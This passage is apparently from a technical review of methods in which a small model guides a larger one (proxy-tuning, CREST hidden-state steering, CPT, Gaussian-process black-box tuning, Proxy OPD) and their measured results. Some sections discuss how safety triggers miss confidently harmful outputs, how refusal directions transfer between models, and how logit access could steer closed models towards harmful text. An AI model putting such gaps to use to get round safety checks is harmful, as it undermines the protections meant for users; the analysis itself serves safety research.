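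The rule used to read a model's answers can greatly change its score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same arithmetic answers from Qwen3-8B. The model scored 90.4% when the rule took the last number, 87.9% when it took the number after the expected marker, and 54.6% when it looked for certain phrases or an equals sign.

In that test the last-number rule gave the highest score, but it fails when text follows the answer. *vSkipper* (2026) describes a model that sometimes added "Confidence: 95%", so the rule took 95 as the answer. For one model in *zip2zip++* (2026), the last-number rule gave a score of 49%, compared with 66% for a rule that looks for a marked answer. Both papers ended up using the marked answer if there is one and the last number otherwise.

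Gan and colleagues reject this kind of repair because every subject would need its own rule for finding the answer. That objection is fair for medical advice or code, but they measured buried answers only in arithmetic. Cutting each output at its first stop token and grading it again would show how many answers were already correct at that point. Even if nearly all were, the extra text would still use computation and could confuse a reader.

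#### Mismatch, not size

The guides in this experiment have 8 or 9 billion parameters and Mathstral has 7 billion, so the guides cannot have failed because they were too small. The failure must come from some mismatch between the models.

Gan and colleagues attribute it to the guide's lack of specialist knowledge, but that explanation does not fit school arithmetic well. Qwen3-8B scored 90.4% in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, well above Mathstral's 79.0%. The prompts may have differed, but a guide that solves this many problems alone surely knows enough to recognise a finished answer. Its habits after finishing are a more likely cause. If so, the buried answers are more relevant to the fourth premise, that the models' writing habits match, than to the fifth.

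### Errors made with confidence

The fifth premise matters more for safety, because the guide can correct the specialist only when something triggers the guide. Specialist training makes a model more confident in its subject, and that confidence can extend to answers it should not give. If the specialist gives every token of such an answer a probability above 0.4, neither Nudging nor BlendIn uses the guide.

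A threshold high enough to catch such tokens would also let the guide influence ordinary technical steps and decisions to stop.

This follows from how the trigger works. Gan and colleagues say it misses a "non-negligible fraction" of harmful outputs, but they don't give a figure.

Research on factual errors suggests that confident mistakes are common. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models give many wrong answers with high certainty even when they are able to give the right one. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested whether uncertainty signals could identify DeepSeek V4 Flash's wrong answers to questions that used a word in a special sense without defining it. When a random wrong answer was compared with a random right one, the signals showed less certainty for the wrong one about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. For common words with a new meaning, the figure was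 between 46% and 56%. These signals concern whole answers, so they are only indirect evidence about a trigger based on single tokens.

Confident errors may also be harder to change once a method intervenes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) shifted the internal representations of three models towards "I don't know" on questions of fact. Among wrong answers that appeared in at most two of five samples, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Among those that appeared in at least four, it rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. A better trigger for intervening might therefore not be enough on its own.

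### CREST: steering internal representations

Gan and colleagues propose CREST, which does not combine the two models' token probabilities. For each token a model processes, each layer produces a *hidden state*, a list of several thousand numbers. The last layer's hidden state determines the logits. Researchers have found that adding a suitable list of numbers, called a *direction*, to the hidden states can change a model's behaviour, for example by making it more likely to refuse requests.

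CREST builds on *InferAligner*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They subtracted Llama-2-chat's average hidden state on 64 harmless prompts from its average on 64 harmful ones. They then added the resulting direction to the hidden states of three Llama-2-7B models, tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics, but only when a check on the tuned model's own hidden states flagged the request as harmful. Without steering, the tuned models gave harmful answers to 32% to 38% of harmful requests. Steering reduced this to zero for all three and left their accuracy on specialist tasks unchanged.

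All the models had the same architecture, so the direction from one could be used in another without conversion. But Wang and colleagues had trained these specialists from the untuned Llama-2, which had no safety training to lose, so the test does not quite match the case at issue here. When they started from the chat version and mixed general conversations into the training data, the specialists gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time without a guide. Guidance may therefore be unnecessary for someone who is training a specialist, and is more useful to someone who has only the finished model.

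#### How CREST works

CREST adds a conversion step so that the guide can come from another family. The setup, which users run once for each pair of models and subject, has three parts:

1. Both models read 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. CREST picks the guide layer where the two groups' average hidden states differ most, usually one of the last, and the specialist layer at the same relative depth.
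2. It fits a matrix that converts the guide's hidden states into the specialist's as accurately as possible on those 100 prompts.
3. The specialist begins answering safe and unsafe prompts, and CREST records the average difference between its hidden states in the two cases. This difference serves as a danger detector.

For each request, the specialist first writes up to 15 tokens by itself, and the detector scores the specialist's hidden state. If the score is below a threshold, the specialist finishes the answer without steering. Otherwise, CREST takes the guide's hidden state for the request with a safety instruction in front, and subtracts the guide's hidden state for the text the specialist has just written. CREST converts the difference with the matrix and adds the result to the specialist's hidden states for the next 50 tokens. A request that only just reaches the threshold is steered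 at half the maximum strength.

This design partly answers the objection in the fifth premise. Recognising a dangerous request may take specialist knowledge, so the design uses the specialist's own states to detect such requests and takes only the direction towards a safe answer from the guide. This is in some tension with the reason for using an outside guide, which is that specialist training has damaged the specialist's own ability to tell what is safe. The approach works only if the specialist can still recognise danger, even though it no longer acts on it. Wang and colleagues suspected that models without safety training can recognise danger without acting on it, and their results support this.

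CREST also changes the probability of the stop token while it steers, although Gan and colleagues say it leaves that probability entirely unmodified. During the 50 steered tokens, changing the hidden states changes the logits computed from them, including the stop token's. Steering of this kind can keep a model from stopping. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found a direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B check its reasoning less. When he added the opposite direction at full strength, 55% of outputs ran to the length limit, compared with 0.75% normally. CREST reduces this risk by steering only flagged requests, and only for a short stretch.

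#### Results and costs

CREST used Llama-3.1-8B as the guide for all three specialists. Nudging and BlendIn used guides from the specialists' own families, to reduce the problem with stop tokens. Lower is better for insecure code, and all figures are percentages:

| Safety test | Specialist alone | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with security flaws | 18 | 17 | 18 | 14 |
| Safe responses, mathematics model | 92 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
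| Refusals of unsafe medical requests | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

The headline gain of "up to 22.2%" is the relative size of the fall from 18% to 14% for code, a difference of about 14 programs out of 351. Each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the improvement could be partly chance. The mathematics model beat Nudging by only about five questions out of 450, and the medical model had almost no room to improve.

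Performance on specialist tasks barely changed, but those tests use harmless requests, which the detector should let through without steering. The results show that the detector rarely flags such requests by mistake, but they give little evidence about the quality of the answers CREST does steer. Making the threshold much lower, so that CREST steered more requests, cut the share of insecure programs to 10%, but it also cut the code model's success rate on a programming test from about 23% to 5%. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from code that no longer works.

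The medical results depend on which part of the answer the judge scores, much as the arithmetic results depend on which number the grader checks. When the first few tokens were removed, CREST's score fell from 99% to 96%, and 24 answers appeared less safe than the specialist's, but in 17 of those the missing words were the refusal.

CREST is much faster than the token-level methods because it runs the guide at most twice per request. It took 1.3 times as long as the specialist alone, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7.0 times for Nudging. It still needs both models in memory, access to their hidden states, and suitable safe and unsafe prompts for each subject. Gan and colleagues did not test it against deliberate attempts to get around a model's safety training.

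### Mapping directions between models

The conversion matrix is the least certain part of CREST. Each of the guide's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, but the matrix is fitted to only 100 pairs of guide and specialist states, so infinitely many matrices fit perfectly. The usual choice turns every direction from the guide into a weighted mixture of the specialist's own 100 states, half of which came from unsafe prompts. Much of the safety direction may therefore come from the specialist itself.

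This might explain why the choice of guide made little difference. The rate of insecure code was 14% with Llama, 15% with Gemma and 16% with Qwen. Gan and colleagues see this as evidence that the method is robust. To find out what the guide contributes, they would need to compare it with a random direction and with one taken from the specialist alone.

Studies that fitted their maps on much more text give better evidence that directions can move between models. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used ten million tokens to map Gemma-2-2b's hidden states to those of Gemma-2-9b. A direction that reduces refusals, mapped from the smaller model, had about the same effect on the larger model as one found there directly. But results vary by behaviour. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions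 between the same two sizes to change the language of the answer, and some languages transferred well and others poorly.

Sadeghi and Becker mapped directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and positive sentiment, the mapped directions kept between 44% and 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, so changing families weakens a direction but doesn't necessarily eliminate its effect.

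Vitenko made the largest jump in size, mapping the direction for shorter reasoning from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models, the biggest with 235 billion parameters. After he tuned its strength for each model, the direction shortened answers to a set of mathematics problems by 30% to 35%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone did not cause the shortening. On competition problems, the larger models lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy, perhaps because some of the checks they skipped were necessary.

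#### Why small models failed at a harder task

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In its experiments, one model processed the text, a linear map converted its last hidden state, and another model's output layer turned the result into the next token. All the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed in the processing role, even when paired with a model from the same family. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B have identical tokenizers, but together they scored only 1.8 out of 10 for quality, while the 8B model alone scored 7.1. The best pair, Qwen2.5-7B with the output layer of the 14B version, scored 4.7.

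The small model's task is much harder here than in steering, because only the output layer of the large model runs. The small model has to process the question and plan the answer on its own. The map must then convert every hidden state accurately enough for the output layer to pick the right token, and each wrong token becomes part of the context for later ones. In steering, the large model does its own processing and the map converts only a direction. If the conversion is poor, the steering is weaker or slightly off target, but the large model can still write a coherent answer.

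The depth at which the maps work also differs between studies. Gorbett and Jana could generate text only by mapping the last one or two layers. Sadeghi and Becker steered at 44% of the models' depth and Vitenko at about 70%.

The failure below 2 billion parameters therefore does not set a minimum size for a guide that supplies only a direction. Vitenko's 1.7B model did this successfully, but its direction changed the length of the reasoning, not safety. Every guide Gan and colleagues used with CREST was larger than its specialist. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer one with 70 billion.

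## Training the small model with its target in view

Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model alone and then uses it to correct a different model. Several newer methods train the small model together with the base model, or with a substitute for it. This usually improves results, but it makes the small model specific to one base model, and much of the appeal of guidance is that one small model can guide many larger ones.

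### Putting the large model into the loss

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, call the problem an inconsistency between training and use. Ordinary tuning adjusts the guide to minimise a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how badly the guide's own logits fit the correct answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(s_{\text{guide}},\,y\right)$$

Their method, Consistent Proxy Tuning (CPT), applies the loss to the combined logits:

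$$\mathcal{L}\left(s_{\text{guide}}+\alpha\,(s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{small}}),\,y\right)$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, these are the logits that proxy-tuning uses to generate text. Training updates only the guide and leaves the base model and the small untuned model fixed.

Suppose the correct answer to some kind of question is "Yes" 80% of the time, and no model can tell which cases are which. The small untuned model is evenly split, but the base model favours "No" by 4 to 1. Ordinary tuning teaches the guide to answer "Yes" with odds of 4 to 1. Adding the base model's logits and subtracting the small untuned model's divides those odds by four, so the combination is evenly split. Under CPT, the loss keeps falling until the combination reaches 4 to 1, which requires the guide to give odds of 16 to 1.

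| Probability of "Yes" (correct: 80%) | Ordinary guide | Guide trained with this base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 80% | 94% |
| With the base model that leans towards "No" | 50% | 80% |
| With another base model that is evenly split | 80% | 94% |

The specially trained guide has learned to offset one model's bias, so it overcorrects a model that doesn't have that bias, as the last row shows.

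With CPT, the guide also doesn't have to learn what the base model already knows. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, guide A gave the right city a probability of only 0.30, but the combination gave it 0.70. If the training data contain that question, ordinary tuning uses the guide's own loss of 1.20 and trains it to give the right city. CPT uses the combination's loss of 0.36, which leaves less to correct.

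This removes the need for the first premise, that tuning changes small and large models in nearly the same way. CPT minimises the same loss as direct tuning of the large model but changes only the small model's parameters, so what the small model can learn still limits the result.

He and colleagues tested CPT with Llama-2-7B as the guide and Llama-2-13B as the base model. The six tasks were trivia, science questions (ARC-Challenge), common-sense questions, judging grammar (CoLA), recognising paraphrases (MRPC) and sorting news articles by topic. Accuracy, in percent, was:

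| Task | Base 13B | 7B guide alone | Proxy-tuning | CPT | Directly tuned 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.8 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.9 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 66.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.7 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 81.9 |
| CoLA | 71.0 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| MRPC | 68.0 | 69.0 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| AG-News | 64.2 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Average | 54.9 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 76.5 |

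With plain proxy-tuning, the guided 13B model did no better on average than the 7B guide alone, and guidance made the 13B model worse on ARC-Challenge. CPT beat the guide on every task and raised the average share of the gap closed from 73% to 84%. Some of the differences on individual tasks are tiny; on MRPC, for example, CPT beat direct tuning by three questions out of 387.

He and colleagues also varied the weight $\alpha$ separately in training and in use. On ARC-Challenge and two image datasets, accuracy was generally highest when the two weights were close, which supports their view that consistency itself matters. Training and use still differ in one way, because CPT trains on the correct answers in the data, while in use the models continue text they have written together. This difference could matter a lot in a long solution, though it hardly matters when the answer is a single letter.

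### Fewer queries to the large model

CPT needs the base model's logits for every training example, and some training sets contain almost 400,000 examples. Users who run the base model themselves can compute the logits once and store them, but this may be expensive for those who pay for each query.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replace most of the queries with estimates. The estimates come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar cases and also reports how uncertain each prediction is. The procedure has four steps:

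1. The small untuned model processes every training example. The method keeps an example only if its content and the small model's logits both differ enough from those of the examples already kept.
2. The base model supplies its logits for the kept examples, usually about 1% of the data.
3. The Gaussian process learns to predict the base model's logits for the rest.
4. The guide trains on the CPT loss with the predicted logits. Where a prediction is especially uncertain, the method queries the base model after all.

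The base model itself is used again once training is over. Xie and colleagues tested four pairs of models on eleven classification and multiple-choice tasks. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Small and large model | Large, untuned | Small, fully tuned | Proxy-tuning | CPT | Gaussian process | Large, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
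| Mistral-7B, v0.1 and v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 |

The Gaussian process matched CPT with about 1.5% of the queries. The headline improvement was from 55.9% to 86.9% with Llama-2, but the small model reached 85.3% alone, so the large model contributed much less than the improvement suggests. With the Mistral pair, whose two models are the same size, a user would do best to run the tuned model alone.

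Surprisingly, the approximation does as well as the real logits. On CoLA, the method worked well even when the Gaussian process was trained on only two of the 8,551 training sentences. Xie and colleagues suggest that the approximation captures the broad structure of the large model's predictions, and that the noise in its estimates may keep the guide from overfitting. But two sentences contain very little information about which cases the base model gets right. Perhaps the approximation mainly helps the guide offset the base model's general bias towards one answer, as in the "Yes" and "No" example.

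They also warn against a large $\alpha$. If the base model's logits are noisy or wrong, a high weight passes those errors on to the guide, and they can outweigh the training data. They used 0.8 and recommend 0.6 to 1.4, while He and colleagues recommend 1.2 to 2.0. Users probably need to test the setting on their own task.

Training with the base model made little difference when data were scarce. On reduced training sets of 100 to 12,000 examples, the fully tuned 7B model averaged 66.6%, plain proxy-tuning 72.5% and the Gaussian-process method 72.9%. Plain proxy-tuning therefore accounted for almost all of the gain over the tuned 7B model. The inconsistency seems to do more harm once the guide has learned its task thoroughly, which fits the earlier argument that a large base model has less to add to such a guide.

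A final test used Qwen-Plus, a commercial model that provides probabilities for only its five most likely tokens. This was enough for yes-or-no questions, because both words were almost always among the five. With 31 training queries, accuracy on a 275-question test of logical implication rose from 90.9% to between 91.3% and 93.5%, depending on the size of the guide. That is one to seven more correct answers. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt raised the number of correct answers by two.

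### When the target is unavailable during training

Even a few queries may be too many if the training data are private and must stay on the user's device. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) addresses this case by using an intermediate model to guide the small model's training. The large model is used only at inference, so the same small model could in principle guide several large models.

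In tests of language modelling, topic classification and question answering, the method raised accuracy by up to 5% and lowered *perplexity* by up to 6 points compared with plain proxy-tuning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text and is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step. Both figures are maximums, so typical gains are smaller.

The paper reports that plain proxy-tuning can do worse than either model alone when the two models' pretrained knowledge differs a lot. This fits results from Ouyang and colleagues, whose 7B mathematics pair closed 84% of the gap with a 14B base model but only 63% with a 32B one. But a knowledge gap can't be the whole cause. In Xie and colleagues' tests, plain proxy-tuning of Qwen3-14B with an 8B guide scored below both models, even though they are from the same family and fairly close in size. A difference in the probabilities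 the two models give to possible answers would be enough to hurt performance, even if their knowledge were the same.

*KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) does not use the large model's probabilities, because these are often unavailable or unstable. It prompts the large model to write out its knowledge and reasoning, then trains the small model to adapt that text to the task. This method needs only text from the large model, but it lacks the token-by-token correction that CPT improves.

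### Guiding long reasoning

In long solutions, the guide has to continue text that may look unlike its own. Zhang and colleagues, who steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B reasoning model, tried to prepare the guide for this with a second round of training. Each model wrote five solutions to every problem in a set of hard mathematics problems. From these, they built two kinds of preference pairs:

- the base model's correct short solution, preferred over the guide's wrong long one
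- the guide's correct long solution, preferred over the base model's wrong short one

The first kind is meant to stop the guide from spoiling what the base model gets right, and the second to make it more confident in correcting the base model's mistakes. Tuning the guide on 10,000 pairs raised the combination's average score on six benchmarks from 42.5% to 43.5%. The combination then closed 34% of the gap to the 32B model that learned from 800,000 examples, up from 30% before tuning. The gains were mostly in mathematics, and the code score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, probably because all the pairs were mathematical. Guidance can help with code when the guide has trained on it. Ouyang and colleagues used a 7B guide trained by reinforcement learning on code to raise a 14B model's average on three coding benchmarks from 62.1% to 66.5%.

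The choice of training data mattered more than having extra training. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 57.2% unguided. With differently trained guides, it scored:

| Extra training for the guide | Guided score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2% |
| Both kinds of pairs | 63.7% |
| Only the guide's correct solutions over the base model's wrong ones | 57.2% |
| Only the base model's correct solutions over the guide's wrong ones | 51.9% |
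| The guide's own correct solutions over its own wrong ones | 58.8% |
| Imitating correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9% |
| Imitating the guide's own correct solutions | 55.6% |
| Imitating the base model's correct solutions | 44.7% |

Training on the full mixture improved guidance by only 1.5 points over the guide with no extra training, and every other version made guidance worse. Zhang and colleagues report that imitating correct solutions from either model made the guide better at reasoning alone, but the two guides trained this way were among the three worst at guiding. A small model that reasons better alone is therefore not always a better guide. This is the inconsistency that He and colleagues describe, though the answers here are much longer.

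Using a larger guide helped far more than adapting the small one. A 7B reasoning model with no extra training raised the AMC23 score to 69.9%. On the 2024 AIME, it raised the score to 35.8%, compared with 22.5% for the original 1.5B guide and 22.1% for the adapted one. Zhang and colleagues don't report the 7B model's scores on its own, so it is unclear how much the 32B model contributed.

Their method also takes only partial account of the base model. The loss never uses the base model's logits, and each model writes its training solutions alone, so the guide never learns from text the two have produced together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of pairs can't cover new kinds of error that appear in use, and suggest continued training on fresh outputs.

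Some of the failures Zhang and colleagues describe with the original guide are of this kind. In one problem, two players take turns removing either one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The guided model correctly worked out that 21 tokens is a winning position, then listed it among the losing ones. This error hid the repeating pattern that would have solved the problem, so the model went back to checking positions one at a time and could not reach 2,024 within the length limit. In a geometry problem, it lacked the one idea it needed and derived the same condition repeatedly for more than 1,000 tokens of text before guessing. The guide had kept the larger model reasoning, which doesn't help when neither model has the missing idea. They suggest lowering the guidance strength when the text begins to repeat.

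### One guide for one model

None of the experiments by He, Xie or Zhang and their colleagues tests a guide on a base model other than the one it was adapted to, so the loss from switching base models is unknown. The "Yes" and "No" example suggests that a guide used this way could do worse than an ordinary one.

Ordinary guides do seem to be reusable. Zhang and colleagues applied their original 1.5B guide, which is based on Qwen, to large models from the Llama, OLMo and EXAONE families, matching tokens between vocabularies by spelling. The guide improved all three on a set of mathematics problems, and EXAONE-3.5-32B gained 25.9 percentage points. These models had already been instruction-tuned, so the guide only had to add longer reasoning.

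An adapted guide must be retrained whenever the base model changes. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, fitting the Gaussian process on a large dataset took about half an hour, but training the small model took around 16 hours on six consumer graphics cards. That may be acceptable for a company that uses one large model for a year, but it is much less attractive to someone who wants to try each new model as it appears.

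Users also need access to logits, which they can't always get. Liu and colleagues urge developers to share their models' output probabilities so that others can adapt the models, but He and colleagues point out that the same access would let people steer a closed model towards harmful text. They suggest that providers monitor for misuse and limit how often users can query the model.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, keep the guide general and adapt the large model to it. The large model writes answers, the small pair's tuning difference scores each token, and training adjusts the large model's parameters to favour tokens with high scores while staying close to its original version. At each token, the ideal result is

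$$p_{\text{result}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}\times\left(\frac{p_{\text{guide}}}{p_{\text{small}}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This gives the same result as logit-offset guidance with a strength of $1/\lambda$, but the large model is trained to produce it directly, so the small models don't have to run when the large model is in use.

Fu and colleagues compared training on only the tuning difference with ordinary on-policy distillation from the tuned small model, which also passes on that model's weaknesses. An 8B model trained by a 1.7B one scored 8.3 points higher in mathematics and 3.4 points higher in code when it learned from only the tuning difference. This is good evidence that the tuning difference is more useful to another model than the small model's full predictions.

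The training times are less favourable. Once a 4B model had finished its reinforcement learning, passing the change on to an 8B model took about 15% of the time that direct reinforcement learning would have taken. But the 4B model's own training was long, so Fu and colleagues project that reusing it for four large models would save only about 15% of the total time. If all four would take equally long to train directly, these figures imply that the small model's training took nearly three times as long as training one 8B model directly, and that the method starts to save time only with the fourth model. A user who can download a finished guide skips the small model's training.

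### Preferences instead of right answers

In nearly all of these tests, a program can check whether an answer is right. Preference tuning might benefit less from including the base model in the loss, because it teaches the guide a change from its starting point rather than a fixed result.

The method that Rafailov and colleagues derived compares two answers by their implicit rewards. For the guided model, the implicit reward of each token is

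$$\log\frac{p_{\text{result}}}{p_{\text{base}}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{guide}}}{p_{\text{small}}}-\log Z$$

The base model appears only in $Z$, the rescaling sum. If both answers are one token long, $Z$ is the same for both and cancels out, so the guide learns the same thing with or without the base model. Training on example answers creates an inconsistency at the first token, as the "Yes" and "No" case shows, but training on preferences creates one only in longer answers, where two different texts lead to different values of $Z$.

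CPT's gains on multiple-choice questions are therefore weak evidence about how it would affect helpfulness or tone. Zhang and colleagues used preference tuning, but they chose the preferred solution by whether its final answer was correct. Fu and colleagues came closest to testing broader behaviour when they passed on changes for mathematics, code and instruction following together. Compared with passing on each change separately, this improved mathematics and code but made instruction following worse. None of these studies measured whether the guided model became more helpful or better at deciding which requests to refuse.
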